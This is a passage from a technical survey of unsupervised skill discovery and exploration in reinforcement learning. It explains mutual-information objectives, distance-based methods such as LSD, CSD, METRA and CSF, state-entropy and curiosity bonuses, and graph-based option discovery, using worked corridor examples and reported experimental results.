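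The loss is about 3%, but it can be much smaller. In the corridor where half of all steps fail, choosing "left twice", "stay" and "right twice" equally often loses less than a thousandth of a bit compared with the best proportions. The counterexample proves that a uniform distribution over a fixed number of labels can fall short of capacity, but it doesn't establish whether the shortfall matters for a robot with many skills.

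More labels would remove the loss in this case. With five equally likely labels, three can stand for the reliable skill and two for the noisy one, which reproduces the best proportions exactly. A continuous label can reproduce any proportions. For example, let $u$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the policy run the reliable skill when $u$ is below 0.6 and the noisy skill otherwise. The agent then uses the two skills with probabilities 3/5 and 2/5. The state depends on $u$ only through the skill, so $u$ and the state share the same 0.322 bits.

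Ji and colleagues use the same construction to prove that uniform labels lose no generality. For any distribution over skills, some function maps a continuous uniform label to a skill with that distribution, and the policy can incorporate this function. They conclude that methods should use continuous uniform labels, which recover the full capacity without a learned distribution that might collapse.

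The proof assumes a policy that can depend on the label arbitrarily, including with a jump at $u = 0.6$. A neural network usually responds to its inputs more smoothly, so it would choose intermediate values of $a$ for labels near 0.6. Training can also be harder. When Gregor and colleagues replaced VIC's small set of labels with a continuous space, only some of their runs succeeded.

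## Objectives that make skills travel

Mutual information measures how reliably the label can be inferred from a state, regardless of how far apart the states are. In the corridor without slips, the skills "stay in cell 5" and "step to cell 6" give 1 bit if the agent uses them equally often, the same as "go to cell 1" and "go to cell 9". Likewise, a robot gets the same score whether its two skills end a millimetre or ten metres apart, as long as the classifier never confuses them.

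This is because mutual information stays the same under any invertible change of the state, so $I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z)$ for every invertible $f$. For example, stretching a map of the final states by a factor of 10,000 doesn't change the mutual information, because each point on the new map still corresponds to exactly one point on the old one.

Noise brings back some dependence on distance. Suppose a robot's two skills end at two points, and its position sensor has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The reading carries 0.49 bits about the skill label if the points are 2 mm apart, 0.91 bits at 4 mm, and 1.00 bits at 8 mm. The agent therefore has a reason to separate its skills by a few times the size of the error, but no further. In a simulator with little noise, that distance can be tiny.

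*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the state of simulated robots changed between the start and end of an episode. After training with DIAYN or DADS, the half-cheetah and the ant changed their state less than they did under a random policy. With continuous labels, DIAYN taught the ant to hold different postures on the spot. The longer DIAYN and DADS skills were trained, the less useful they were when the half-cheetah had to clear hurdles. Postures are easier to learn and predict than walking, so training tends to settle on them. Half-cheetahs did learn to run in the original DIAYN experiments, which is compatible with this result because running and posing can both maximize the objective.

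One remedy is to show the classifier only the robot's position, as Eysenbach and colleagues did with the ant. Seohong Park and various co-authors developed three methods that instead build a measure of distance into the reward.

### Rewarding distance in the state space

The method in the 2022 paper, Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery (LSD), starts from VIC, which infers the label from where a skill ends. Suppose the labels are vectors, and a learned function $\phi$ turns each state into a vector of the same length. The classifier takes the change in $\phi$ over the episode as its guess at the label, with a normally distributed error. Up to constants, VIC's objective is then

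$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z - (\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)) \cdot z\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)\|^2 + \text{const}$$

The first term on the right grows when $\phi$ changes in the direction of the label. The second penalises large changes, so the agent gains nothing by overshooting the label. LSD keeps only the first term.

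On its own, that term has a trivial solution, because $\phi$ could assign enormous values to states that hardly differ. LSD therefore adds a Lipschitz constraint, a limit on how steeply a function can change:

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le \|x - y\| \quad \text{for all states } x, y$$

A large change in $\phi$ now requires an equally large change in the state. In the corridor, $\phi$ can be the cell number, with skill labels $-1$ and $+1$. A skill with the label $+1$ that starts in cell 5 scores 1 if it ends in cell 6 and 4 if it ends in cell 9, although both outcomes are equally easy to distinguish from those of a skill that goes left.

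Skills can all travel far and still be alike. If the labels have a non-zero average, the agent can collect reward by travelling to the same remote state under every label. LSD prevents this by centring the labels on zero. With 16 separate labels, the ant learned five ways of walking, six of turning, three postures and two flips.

Park and colleagues compared LSD with six earlier methods and repeated each experiment eight times. With continuous labels, the ant learned to walk far from its starting point in almost every direction. It went farther than ants trained with versions of DIAYN and DADS that could use only position to tell skills apart. Removing the directional reward, the use of changes in $\phi$, or the Lipschitz constraint drastically shrank the area the ant covered. Adding the constraint to DIAYN did not help, because DIAYN's reward does not encourage large changes in $\phi$.

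The function $\phi$ also lets the agent choose a skill for a given goal $g$ without further training. It takes the label that points from the current state to the goal:

$$z = \frac{\phi(g) - \phi(s)}{\|\phi(g) - \phi(s)\|}$$

up to a constant scale, and repeats this choice as it moves. In one test, a point-shaped agent had practised in episodes of only ten steps and then had 100 steps to reach a random goal. With goals up to 10 units away along each axis, LSD succeeded every time and DIAYN in 41% of cases. A variant of DIAYN that chose its actions from the label alone also succeeded every time. With goals up to 80 units away, LSD reached 92%, the variant 15% and ordinary DIAYN 5%. DIAYN's classifier has to guess a label for a place that it has never seen, while LSD needs only a direction.

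LSD's weakness is that it measures how far apart two states are by ordinary (Euclidean) distance, which depends on the units of each variable. Recording an arm's position in millimetres instead of metres makes the same movement count a thousand times more. Park and colleagues rescaled the state variables of their walking robots before training to reduce this effect. Rescaling is not enough for camera images, because a change in lighting can alter more pixels than a step forward does.

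### Giving more weight to what is hard to move

Euclidean distance has another problem when a robot arm is beside a loose object. Both positions are in the same units, so moving the gripper 10 cm counts as much as moving the object 10 cm, even though the gripper is much easier to move. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that both DIAYN and LSD learned to wave the gripper about while ignoring the object. LSD had moved objects in its own tests, but there the researchers had restricted it to the object's position.

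Their method, controllability-aware skill discovery (CSD), keeps LSD's reward and replaces the distance. It trains a model $q(s' \mid s)$ to predict the next state under the agent's current skills, and treats a transition as long if the model finds it unlikely. The model predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma(s)$, which gives

$$d(s, s') = (s' - \mu(s))^\top\, \Sigma(s)^{-1}\, (s' - \mu(s))$$

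A deviation from the prediction therefore counts more the more unusual it is. Suppose the gripper's position typically varies by 5 cm per step and the object's by 0.5 cm. An unexpected gripper movement of 5 cm then has a length of 1, while an object movement of the same size has a length of 100. As the agent learns to push the object, such movements become common and their length shrinks, so the agent earns relatively more reward for movements that are still rare.

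This formula does not define a true distance, since the length from $s$ to $s'$ can differ from the length back, and a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Park and colleagues prove that it does not need to, because limiting $\phi$ by any non-negative function has the same effect as limiting it by some symmetric distance that satisfies the triangle inequality and never exceeds that function. With CSD, the arm learned to push the object in many directions without anyone telling the method to focus on the object.

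"Controllability" in CSD differs from control in the sense of empowerment, because CSD gives more weight to transitions that the agent seldom makes, whether or not they open up further possibilities. The change in $\phi$ must also follow the label, so a rare gust of wind that pushes the agent in a direction unrelated to its label adds nothing on average. The distance changes throughout training, so a given movement has no fixed value.

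### Counting distance in steps

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) uses the temporal distance $d_{\text{temp}}(s_1, s_2)$, which is the smallest number of steps in which the agent could get from $s_1$ to $s_2$. This distance doesn't depend on units or on the agent's current behavior. Cells 5 and 9 of the corridor are 4 steps apart whether the agent observes a cell number or a photograph of the floor.

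METRA, short for metric-aware abstraction, begins with a different measure of dependence between label and state. Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual joint distribution $p(s,z)$ and the distribution $p(s)p(z)$ that would hold if label and state were unrelated. METRA replaces the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Two equally recognisable sets of skills can therefore have very different scores. After several simplifications, the agent's reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

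$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s)) \cdot z$$

subject to the limit

$$\|\phi(s') - \phi(s)\| \le 1$$

for every pair of states that are one step apart. LSD and CSD use the same reward, so the methods differ only in how they limit $\phi$.

The rewards form a telescoping sum, in which every intermediate value of $\phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)) \cdot z = (\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)) \cdot z$$

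The agent receives feedback at every step, but its total reward depends only on how far it ends up from its start in the direction of its label. In the corridor, an agent with the label $+1$ earns 1 for each step to the right and loses 1 for each step to the left, so four steps right earn 4 and pacing back and forth earns nothing.

The limit on single steps also bounds the change in $\phi$ between any two states by their temporal distance. If the shortest path between two states has $k$ steps, and each step changes $\phi$ by at most 1, the whole path changes it by at most $k$. So $\|\phi(u) - \phi(v)\| \le d_{\text{temp}}(u, v)$ for all states, and METRA never has to compute a shortest path. Suppose an ant can reach any posture within ten steps. Posing can then earn it at most 10 per episode, however many distinct postures it learns, while walking can keep earning reward for all 200 steps.

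Because the labels have few dimensions, $\phi$ has to leave out most of the state, and it keeps the directions in which the shortest paths are longest. Under simplifying assumptions, Park and colleagues prove that a squared, linear version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Here, variation is measured by temporal distance. With two-dimensional labels, $\phi$ came to represent the floor position of both the ant and a simulated humanoid, although the humanoid received only camera images.

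The researchers tested METRA in five environments.

| Environment | Observation | Labels | Steps per episode | Goals in the test without further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 29 numbers | 2 dimensions | 200 | up to 50 units away along each axis |
| Half-cheetah | 18 numbers | 16 separate labels | 200 | up to 100 units away |
| Quadruped | images of 64 × 64 pixels | 4 dimensions | 400 | up to 15 units away along each axis |
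| Humanoid | images of 64 × 64 pixels | 2 dimensions | 400 | up to 10 units away along each axis |
| Kitchen | images of 64 × 64 pixels | 24 separate labels | 50 | six tasks, such as opening a microwave |

They compared it with eleven earlier methods. Four learn skills (DIAYN, DADS, LSD and CIC, which combines mutual information with an exploration bonus), six are designed mainly to explore, and one, LEXA, learns to reach goals. Most comparisons used eight runs per method. To measure the coverage of a walking robot's skills, they ran 48 randomly chosen skills and counted the one-unit-wide squares of floor that the robot entered. For the half-cheetah, which moves along a line, they counted intervals instead.

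METRA covered the most ground in most environments and was the only method that learned from images to move the quadruped and the humanoid around. LSD, which had done well when it received the state as numbers, failed with images. The exploration methods could not cover the floor even with the ant, whose state they received as numbers, because they could keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere. The comparison favored them, since it counted every place a method visited during training.

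METRA also did best or nearly best on all five tasks in which a second policy chose a skill every 25 or 50 steps to reach goals or clear hurdles. In the test without further training, which uses LSD's formula to choose a label, METRA outperformed LEXA in all five environments.

Two features of these tests favoured METRA. The floors under the quadruped and the humanoid had a colour gradient, so a camera image showed where the robot was. The coverage score and most of the tasks also concern position on the floor, which METRA's $\phi$ tends to represent. The kitchen is a more independent test, since its tasks involve a kettle, a light switch and cabinet doors. METRA did well there too, but so did several exploration methods.

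The objective can also give too little reward for undoing a step that is hard to reverse. The length of $\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_2)$ is the same in both directions, so it cannot exceed the shorter of the two temporal distances. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 50 steps to climb back, $\phi$ can place the top and the bottom at most one unit apart. The climb then earns a reward of at most 1, although it may be the harder and more useful skill. Park and colleagues suggest using an asymmetric distance but leave this to future work.

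### Is METRA still maximising information?

Park and colleagues presented METRA as an alternative to mutual information. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that mutual information skill learning (MISL) can explain most of METRA's success. It treats the training of $\phi$ and of the policy separately.

METRA is supposed to limit how much $\phi$ changes between each pair of neighbouring states, but the algorithm uses a single adjustable penalty for all pairs, so it constrains only the average change. After training METRA on the ant for 20 million steps, Zheng and colleagues sampled 10,000 transitions and found an average squared change in $\phi$ of 0.9884, close to the predicted value of 1. Individual changes varied widely, and some exceeded the limit, so the guarantee that $\phi$ never exaggerates the temporal distance does not hold exactly in practice.

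They then compare METRA's training of $\phi$ with a contrastive bound on mutual information. Contrastive learning trains a network to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that someone has combined at random. Here a pair consists of a label and a transition. With $\Delta = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$, the bound is

$$I(S,S';Z) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \cdot z\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{\Delta \cdot z'}\right]$$

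where $z'$ is a label drawn at random. The first term is METRA's reward. The second is small when $\Delta$ does not match random labels, and for small steps it is approximately $\|\Delta\|^2 / 2d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the label. Since METRA's penalty also depends on the average of $\|\Delta\|^2$, the two ways of training $\phi$ nearly coincide.

The policy is different. METRA rewards it with $\Delta \cdot z$ alone and omits the second term, which would have discouraged large changes in $\phi$. Zheng and colleagues interpret this reward as an approximate lower bound on

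$$I(S,S';Z) - I(S,S';\Delta)$$

which they relate to the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is relevant. The policy thus maximises information about the label minus another quantity, instead of the information alone.

This analysis led to contrastive successor features (CSF), which trains $\phi$ directly on the contrastive bound, with extra weight on the second term, and gives the policy METRA's reward. The "successor features" network predicts the total future change in $\phi$, discounted over time. The inner product of that prediction with a label gives the expected reward for the label. CSF removes three of METRA's settings and adds one.

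Zheng and colleagues compared CSF with METRA and four other methods in METRA's five environments and a sixth in which a robot arm pushes objects, running each method ten times. In coverage, CSF matched the best earlier methods in four of the six environments, clearly beat METRA with the robot arm and did worse with the quadruped. They also measured the share of time the agent spent at a goal, which is stricter than checking whether it ever reached the goal. By this measure, CSF was better than METRA with the ant and somewhat worse with the quadruped, the humanoid and the kitchen. When a second policy chose the skills, CSF performed similarly to METRA on most tasks and beat the other methods on every task.

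Other experiments used the ant and changed one component at a time. Training METRA's $\phi$ on the contrastive bound made no difference to its coverage. Restoring the omitted term to CSF's policy reward, so that the policy maximised the information bound itself, stopped CSF from discovering any skills. Replacing the difference $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ with a general network that takes both states was equally damaging.

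The results support half of the paper's argument. A bound on mutual information is enough to train $\phi$ without Wasserstein distances, but plain mutual information failed as a reward for the policy, just as it did in the LSD experiments. Distance also still matters in CSF, because its contrastive bound discourages large changes in $\phi$ within a single step, so the agent needs many steps to accumulate a large reward. The difference form also makes the rewards telescope. If a general network replaced the difference, an agent could in principle earn reward at every step by moving back and forth, which may explain why that version failed.

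METRA and CSF tied for first in this comparison, and neither was better throughout. Both still need a lot of practice, and Park and colleagues named inefficient use of experience as METRA's main practical weakness. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) addresses this problem. Zheng and colleagues left open whether CSF would work in environments with many objects, random events or hidden information.

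### Far-reaching control and fine control

Adding a distance to the objective changes which skill set scores best, and this can reduce effective empowerment. For example, suppose the agent starts at the centre of the slip-free corridor with a two-step horizon and a label drawn uniformly from $-1$ to $1$. METRA's reward is proportional to the label, so the best policy goes left twice for every negative label and right twice for every positive one. Its average reward is 1.0, and the final cell carries 1 bit about the label. If the agent instead divides the labels evenly among the five cells it can reach, from left to right, the information rises to 2.32 bits, which is all the empowerment available at the centre, but the average reward falls to 0.8.

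In this example, METRA loses the skills that stop partway. That may not matter much for a robot that has to cross a building, but a hand that has to turn a key to one of several nearby angles needs the intermediate positions. A small region can in principle hold any number of distinguishable states, and empowerment in bits gives a distinguishable key angle the same weight as a distinguishable room. A method that rewards temporal distance gives more weight to the room, which amounts to assuming that later tasks will mostly require travel.

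Distance does not measure potential empowerment either. On the Windy Bridge, where an agent that falls into the water loses all control, METRA would reward crossing into the far part of the open area more than stepping off the bridge, but only because the far part takes more steps to reach. If there were a pool at the far end, a skill that ended in it would get the same reward as one that ended on dry ground the same number of steps away.

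## Rewards for covering and reaching new states

Skills can only give an agent control over states it has found, and a mutual information reward does little to help it find new ones. Campos and colleagues calculated this reward for familiar and new states, assuming perfect estimates and $N$ equally likely skills. In a familiar state that only one skill visits, the reward is $\log N$, or 3.32 bits for ten skills. In a state that no skill has visited, the reward is 0 because the classifier assigns every skill the same probability. The forward form of the objective gives the same two values.

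They then trained both forms in two-dimensional mazes, with ten skills and episodes of 50 steps. The agent observed its position but not the walls. In a maze whose rooms were joined by narrow openings, most skills went to different parts of the first room. Together, the skills covered about the same area as an untrained network with random weights, so training had mostly divided among them the area the agent already reached by chance. The paper plots the paths but gives no coverage scores, though the pattern is clear.

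Other methods reward exploration itself. They differ in what counts as new: a state the agent seldom visits, a state many steps away from those it remembers, or a distant part of a map of the environment.

### Rewarding an even spread of visits

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, asked what an agent without a reward should learn to do, and proposed that it spread its visits over the states as evenly as possible. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the state occupancy of policy $\pi$, the objective is

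$$\max_\pi H(d_\pi)$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm cannot maximise this objective directly, because the value of a state depends on how often the agent already visits it. The paper's algorithm therefore solves a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems and keeps a mixture of policies. The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each episode.

1. Estimate how often the current mixture visits each state.
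2. Give each state a reward equal to the slope of the entropy at that point, which is $-\log d(s)$ up to a constant. A state that takes up three quarters of the agent's time earns 0.42 bits, and one that takes up a quarter earns 2 bits.
3. Train a new policy to maximise this reward.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight $\eta$, scale down the old weights, and repeat.

Suppose the agent starts in the centre of the slip-free corridor, takes two steps, and counts only its final cell. The first policy is "stay", so every other cell within reach has a high reward, and the next policy goes to one of them. After four additions, the mixture can contain one policy for each of the five cells. If the policies have equal weights, the entropy of the final cell is 2.32 bits.

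Hazan and colleagues prove that the algorithm comes within any chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible entropy. For $|S|$ states, their bound on the number of rounds is

$$T \ge \frac{40\,|S|}{0.1\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{\log|S|}{0.1\,\varepsilon}$$

For nine states and a tolerance of 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits), this is about 1.9 million rounds, each of which trains a new policy. This worst-case bound is far too pessimistic to guide practice. In trials with two small control problems and the simulated ant, entropy rose within a few rounds, and the ant reached more distinct squares of floor in the same time as its mixture of policies grew. The experiments, which the researchers called preliminary, compared the method only with random actions.

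Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, generalised the objective. Someone chooses a target distribution $p^*(s)$, which can give little weight to dangerous states, and the agent receives the reward

$$r(s) = \log p^*(s) - \log \rho_\pi(s)$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the share of visits that the agent makes to $s$. The reward is positive in states that the agent visits less often than the target requires and negative in states that it visits too often. With a uniform target, the method maximises state entropy.

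In practice a second model estimates $\rho_\pi$, and training can make the policy and this model oscillate. The agent moves to the left half of its world, the model's estimate of $\rho_\pi$ rises there, the reward on the right rises, and the agent moves to the right. Lee and colleagues observed this oscillation in a small grid. They prevent it by training the policy and the model each against the average of the other's past versions. The final explorer draws at random from all the policies learned during training.

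They tested the method with a simulated arm that had to move a block to unknown goals. Its success rate was 20% higher than the next best method's, and it needed only a quarter as many episodes to match that method's performance. The target distribution gave more weight to states where the arm was near the block and the block was on the table, but the competing methods received the same information as a reward. Without the averaging, the method did only about as well as the next best one, so the averaging seems to account for most of the gain.

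### Coverage is one of two terms

The forward form of mutual information shows how coverage relates to control:

$$I(Z;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

State-entropy methods reward the first term but do not subtract the second.

In the extreme case, every action sends the agent to one of 100 cells at random. Whatever the agent does, the state entropy is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, the highest possible value. Knowing the skill does not help predict the cell, so $H(S \mid Z)$ is also 6.64 bits and the agent has zero bits of control. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues would have nothing to improve, since all cells have the same reward from the start.

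Now suppose the agent can choose a target cell, and each attempt takes it there with probability $c$ and to a random cell otherwise. If it chooses all the cells equally often, coverage stays the same while control rises.

| Chance that the command works | State entropy $H(S)$ | Left to chance $H(S \mid Z)$ | Control $I(Z;S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.64 | 4.28 | 2.36 |
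| 0.9 | 6.64 | 1.12 | 5.52 |
| 1 | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 |

The two measures agree in the last row, as they do in any deterministic world where each skill ends in one known state, because $H(S \mid Z)$ is then zero. They agree only for final states. Over a whole four-step episode, the skills "walk two cells left and wait" and "walk two cells right and wait" have a state entropy of 2.17 bits. Only 0.8 bits of this entropy distinguish the two skills, and the rest comes from each skill passing through several cells.

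An agent can also cover states that it cannot reach on command. If it moves left, right or not at all with equal probability, it eventually spends an equal share of its time in each of the corridor's nine cells. Its state entropy is then 3.17 bits, but its effective empowerment is zero because it has only one policy. More generally, Hazan and colleagues use the standard result that, for every mixture of policies, some single policy has exactly the same state occupancy. The mixture of five corridor policies could serve as a skill set if the agent chose the policy deliberately, but the equivalent single policy would get the same entropy score and give the agent nothing to choose between.

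The agent in the corridor could learn to reach every cell, unlike the one in the random-transport world. By wandering, it collects experience it can learn from, so coverage can contribute to control even when it does not measure control.

Lee and colleagues make the relation explicit in a second version of their method, which trains several policies with labels $z$:

$$r_z(s) = \log p^*(s) - \log \rho_z(s) + \log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

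The last two terms are the classifier reward of DIAYN. The second term rewards a skill for visiting states that the skill itself has seldom visited, and its average is $H(S \mid Z)$. Lee and colleagues conclude that mutual information methods "almost" match a target distribution but omit this term, which may explain why they explore poorly. Mutual information subtracts $H(S \mid Z)$ from $H(S)$ and this term adds it back, so with a uniform target the sum rewards $H(S)$ alone. However, omitting the term is also why the mutual information objective measures control.

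METRA's high coverage scores show that its skills reach many different places, but not that each skill goes to the same place every time.

### Exploring first and learning skills afterwards

Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), a method by Campos and colleagues, handles the two terms in separate stages. It aims to maximize the same mutual information as earlier methods but fixes the distribution of states $p(s)$ in advance, so the skills cannot narrow it to states where they already earn reward.

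In the first stage the agent collects states from as much of the environment as possible. This can be the work of an exploration method, such as that of Lee and colleagues, or of an oracle, a program that simply supplies valid states. The second stage divides these states among the skills without moving the agent. A type of neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each state into one of ten codes and learns to reconstruct the state from its code. The codes become the skill labels, and the reconstruction gives $q(s \mid z)$, a prediction of which states belong to skill $z$. The third stage trains a policy for each label with the reward

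$$r(s,z) = \log q(s \mid z)$$

Campos and colleagues assume that $q(s \mid z)$ is a normal distribution, so the reward rises smoothly towards the middle of the skill's region. The agent is therefore rewarded for moving towards states that none of its policies has yet reached, provided that the exploration stage found them.

Using the exploration method of Lee and colleagues, EDL learned skills that spread over the whole of a square maze, including the right-hand side, which the earlier methods never reached. Separating the stages also made the skills depend less on where the agent started. In a corridor 12 units long, the earlier methods learned entirely different skills when the agent started at the left instead of the centre, but EDL learned nearly the same ones.

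Exploration failed in the maze with narrow openings, so the researchers used the oracle for the first stage. The agent also got stuck in the third stage, because a normal distribution depends on straight-line distance and a wall can separate two points that are close together. The researchers needed an additional training technique to get the agent past these dead ends. The later stages can therefore produce skills for the whole maze if someone supplies the states, but they don't solve the original problem of finding the way out of the first room.

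EDL also assumes that some policy can reliably reach each state worth covering. In the random-transport world, the first stage would find all 100 cells and the second would divide them among ten skills. The third stage would fail because no policy could reach its assigned cells more often than the others.

### Counting steps from memory

Spreading visits evenly across states requires an estimate of how often the agent visits each one, which is difficult when the states are camera images and no image recurs exactly. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) replaces this estimate with a test of whether the agent could have reached the current observation in a few steps from one it remembers.

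A neural network learns to answer this from the agent's history. It takes two observations and estimates the probability that they are at most $k$ steps apart. The positive training examples are pairs that occurred within $k$ steps of each other, and the negative examples are pairs much further apart. The agent then starts each episode with an empty memory $M$ and does the following at every step.

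1. Compare the current observation $o$ with every observation in memory, which gives one probability for each.
2. Combine these into a single similarity score $C(M,o)$. The maximum would be the natural choice, but one mistaken comparison could then decide the result, so the method uses the 90th percentile.
3. Pay the bonus
$$b = \alpha\,(\beta - C(M,o))$$
where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $\beta$ the point at which it changes sign. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a score of 0.1 earns 0.4 and a score of 0.9 costs 0.4.
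4. Add the observation to memory if the bonus exceeds a threshold. If the agent stored every observation, the present one would always be a single step from the last, and nothing would ever count as new.

In three-dimensional mazes without any reward, agents trained with this bonus covered at least four times as much area as agents trained with the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), a standard method that rewards prediction errors. In mazes they had not seen in training, where the only reward was for reaching a distant goal, they reached the goal at least twice as often as the ICM agents.

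Like state entropy, the bonus does not measure control. Suppose a conveyor belt carries the agent to a new cell at every step, and the agent cannot influence where it goes. The agent still collects the bonus, because it is soon many steps from every state in memory.

### The noisy television

Savinov and colleagues designed their bonus to avoid a well-known failure of curiosity. In their example, an agent is in a maze with a valuable goal and a television that shows a random picture each time the agent presses a button on the remote. An agent rewarded for being surprised has no reason to leave the television, because it can never learn to predict the next picture. In their experiments, the ICM agent similarly learned to keep firing its gun, which made its view change.

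The reachability bonus responds differently because the next picture is always one button press away. Once the network has learned that the television's pictures follow each other closely, a new one no longer counts as distant. The network can learn this because the thought experiment assumes a fixed set of pictures. If unfamiliar pictures kept appearing without end, the network would have to recognise television images in general.

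Maximizing state entropy can draw an agent to noise if the noise adds new states. Lee and colleagues tested their method in a grid with a "noisy TV", and it visited all states evenly while prediction-based methods lingered at the noise. But their TV was a cell in which the agent's moves had random results, so it added no new states. Suppose instead that a TV in cell 5 of the corridor shows one of 1,000 random pictures whenever the agent is there, and that the picture is part of the state. Then 1,000 of the 1,008 states are in cell 5, and the agent has to spend 99% of its time there to visit all states equally often.

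Mutual information with the skill label does not have this problem, because a picture that does not depend on the label does not help the classifier predict it. But if the remote control had a button for each picture, the agent could choose any of 1,000 outcomes, which is 9.97 bits of empowerment. Noise alone does not attract an agent seeking empowerment, but these buttons would give it good reason to stay in front of the television, even though controlling the picture is useless.

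### Seeking futures that are hard to predict

Recent work has brought the ideas of distance and prediction together. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward the agent for being in situations that reveal little about where it will go next. One network turns the current state and action into a vector $\phi(s,a)$, another turns a later state $s_f$ into a vector $\psi(s_f)$, and contrastive training moves the two closer together if they come from the same trajectory. The reward is the distance that remains:

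$$r = \|\phi(s,a) - \psi(s_f)\|$$

If the networks were perfect, the average reward for a state and action would be

$$-D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s_f \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(s_f)\big) = H(S_f \mid s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s_f)\right]$$

where $p(s_f)$ is the distribution of later states over all stored experience. The first term on the right is high when many futures are possible. The second is high when these futures lie in familiar territory, so the agent prefers states that it has seen before but cannot easily predict from where it is. As the agent adds new experience, the familiar territory grows and the reward changes.

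Averaged over the agent's behaviour, this objective is approximately $-I(S_f; S, A)$. Maximising it minimises the information that present states and actions carry about the future, while empowerment maximises the information that the agent's choice carries. The two are not exact opposites, because this objective also counts the information in the agent's position. In the random-transport world, present states and actions carry no information about the future, so the divergence is zero and the idealised reward is at its maximum, while empowerment is at its minimum.

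The method works better with a television showing random pictures. If a picture's probability depends only on the agent's current position, it appears in both $p(s_f \mid s,a)$ and $p(s_f)$ and cancels out. Noise in the agent's observations therefore doesn't affect the objective, although randomness in its movement can still be rewarded. In a test on a 256 by 256 grid with a noisy region, the agent still covered the whole grid.

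Mohamed and colleagues measured coverage by counting the distinct positions that the agent or an object reached in five runs. They report the following averages for three amounts of practice.

| Task | What they counted | 30 million steps | 50 million steps | 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | positions of the ant | 1,119 | 1,916 | 2,500 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | positions of the humanoid | 102 | 143 | 230 |
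| Arm with a cube and two bins | positions of the cube | 31,150 | 40,000 | 135,000 |

At 500 million steps the method covered more than ICM and two other exploration methods, and the humanoid learned to escape its maze by jumping over the wall. The closest competitor was ETD, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on Savinov and colleagues' idea by rewarding the agent according to a state's temporal distance from the nearest state in the episode's memory. The two methods performed similarly with the ant. ETD did better with the arm, while the newer method did better with the humanoid and much better in Crafter, a survival game. Mohamed and colleagues chose the best of several settings for their own method but used the published settings for ETD, so small differences between the two are weak evidence that either is better.

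A toy example in the paper shows that both rewards have little to do with control. An agent chooses between two branches of a tree and has no influence on anything afterwards, so neither branch gives it more control than the other. On the left it moves down one level per step, and on the right it stays where it is 90% of the time. Mohamed and colleagues' reward leads it to the left, because it soon reaches the end of that branch, where most of the stored experience is. ETD leads it to the right, where the states are further apart in time.

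### Building options from the transition graph

If an environment has few enough states, one can draw it as a transition graph and use the graph to choose useful skills, or options. Each state is a node, and a line joins two states if a single action can lead from one to the other.

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill Characterization Based on Betweenness*, look for states that lie on many shortest paths. The betweenness of a state $v$ is

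$$B(v) = \sum_{s \ne t \ne v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$, and $w_{st}$ is the importance of that pair. The method creates options that lead to states with a higher betweenness than their neighbours. If a single doorway cell joins two rooms of 25 cells, there are 1,225 pairs of other cells, and the 625 pairs in different rooms all depend on the doorway. In the corridor, the centre has the highest value, with 16 of 28 pairs, and the ends have zero.

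An option that leads to a bottleneck state helps an agent with a goal on the other side, but it can hinder undirected exploration. An agent that starts in the centre of the corridor and moves left or right at random needs 16 steps on average to reach one of the ends. If it also has the option "go to the centre" and chooses it with probability one third whenever it is elsewhere, it needs 57 decisions, because the option keeps returning it to the centre.

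Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, derive options from the overall shape of the graph. They use the graph Laplacian, the matrix $L = D - A$, where $A$ records which states are neighbours and $D$ records how many neighbours each state has. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues assign each state a number that changes slowly from neighbour to neighbour. Each such vector $e$ defines a reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

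$$r(s,s') = e(s') - e(s)$$

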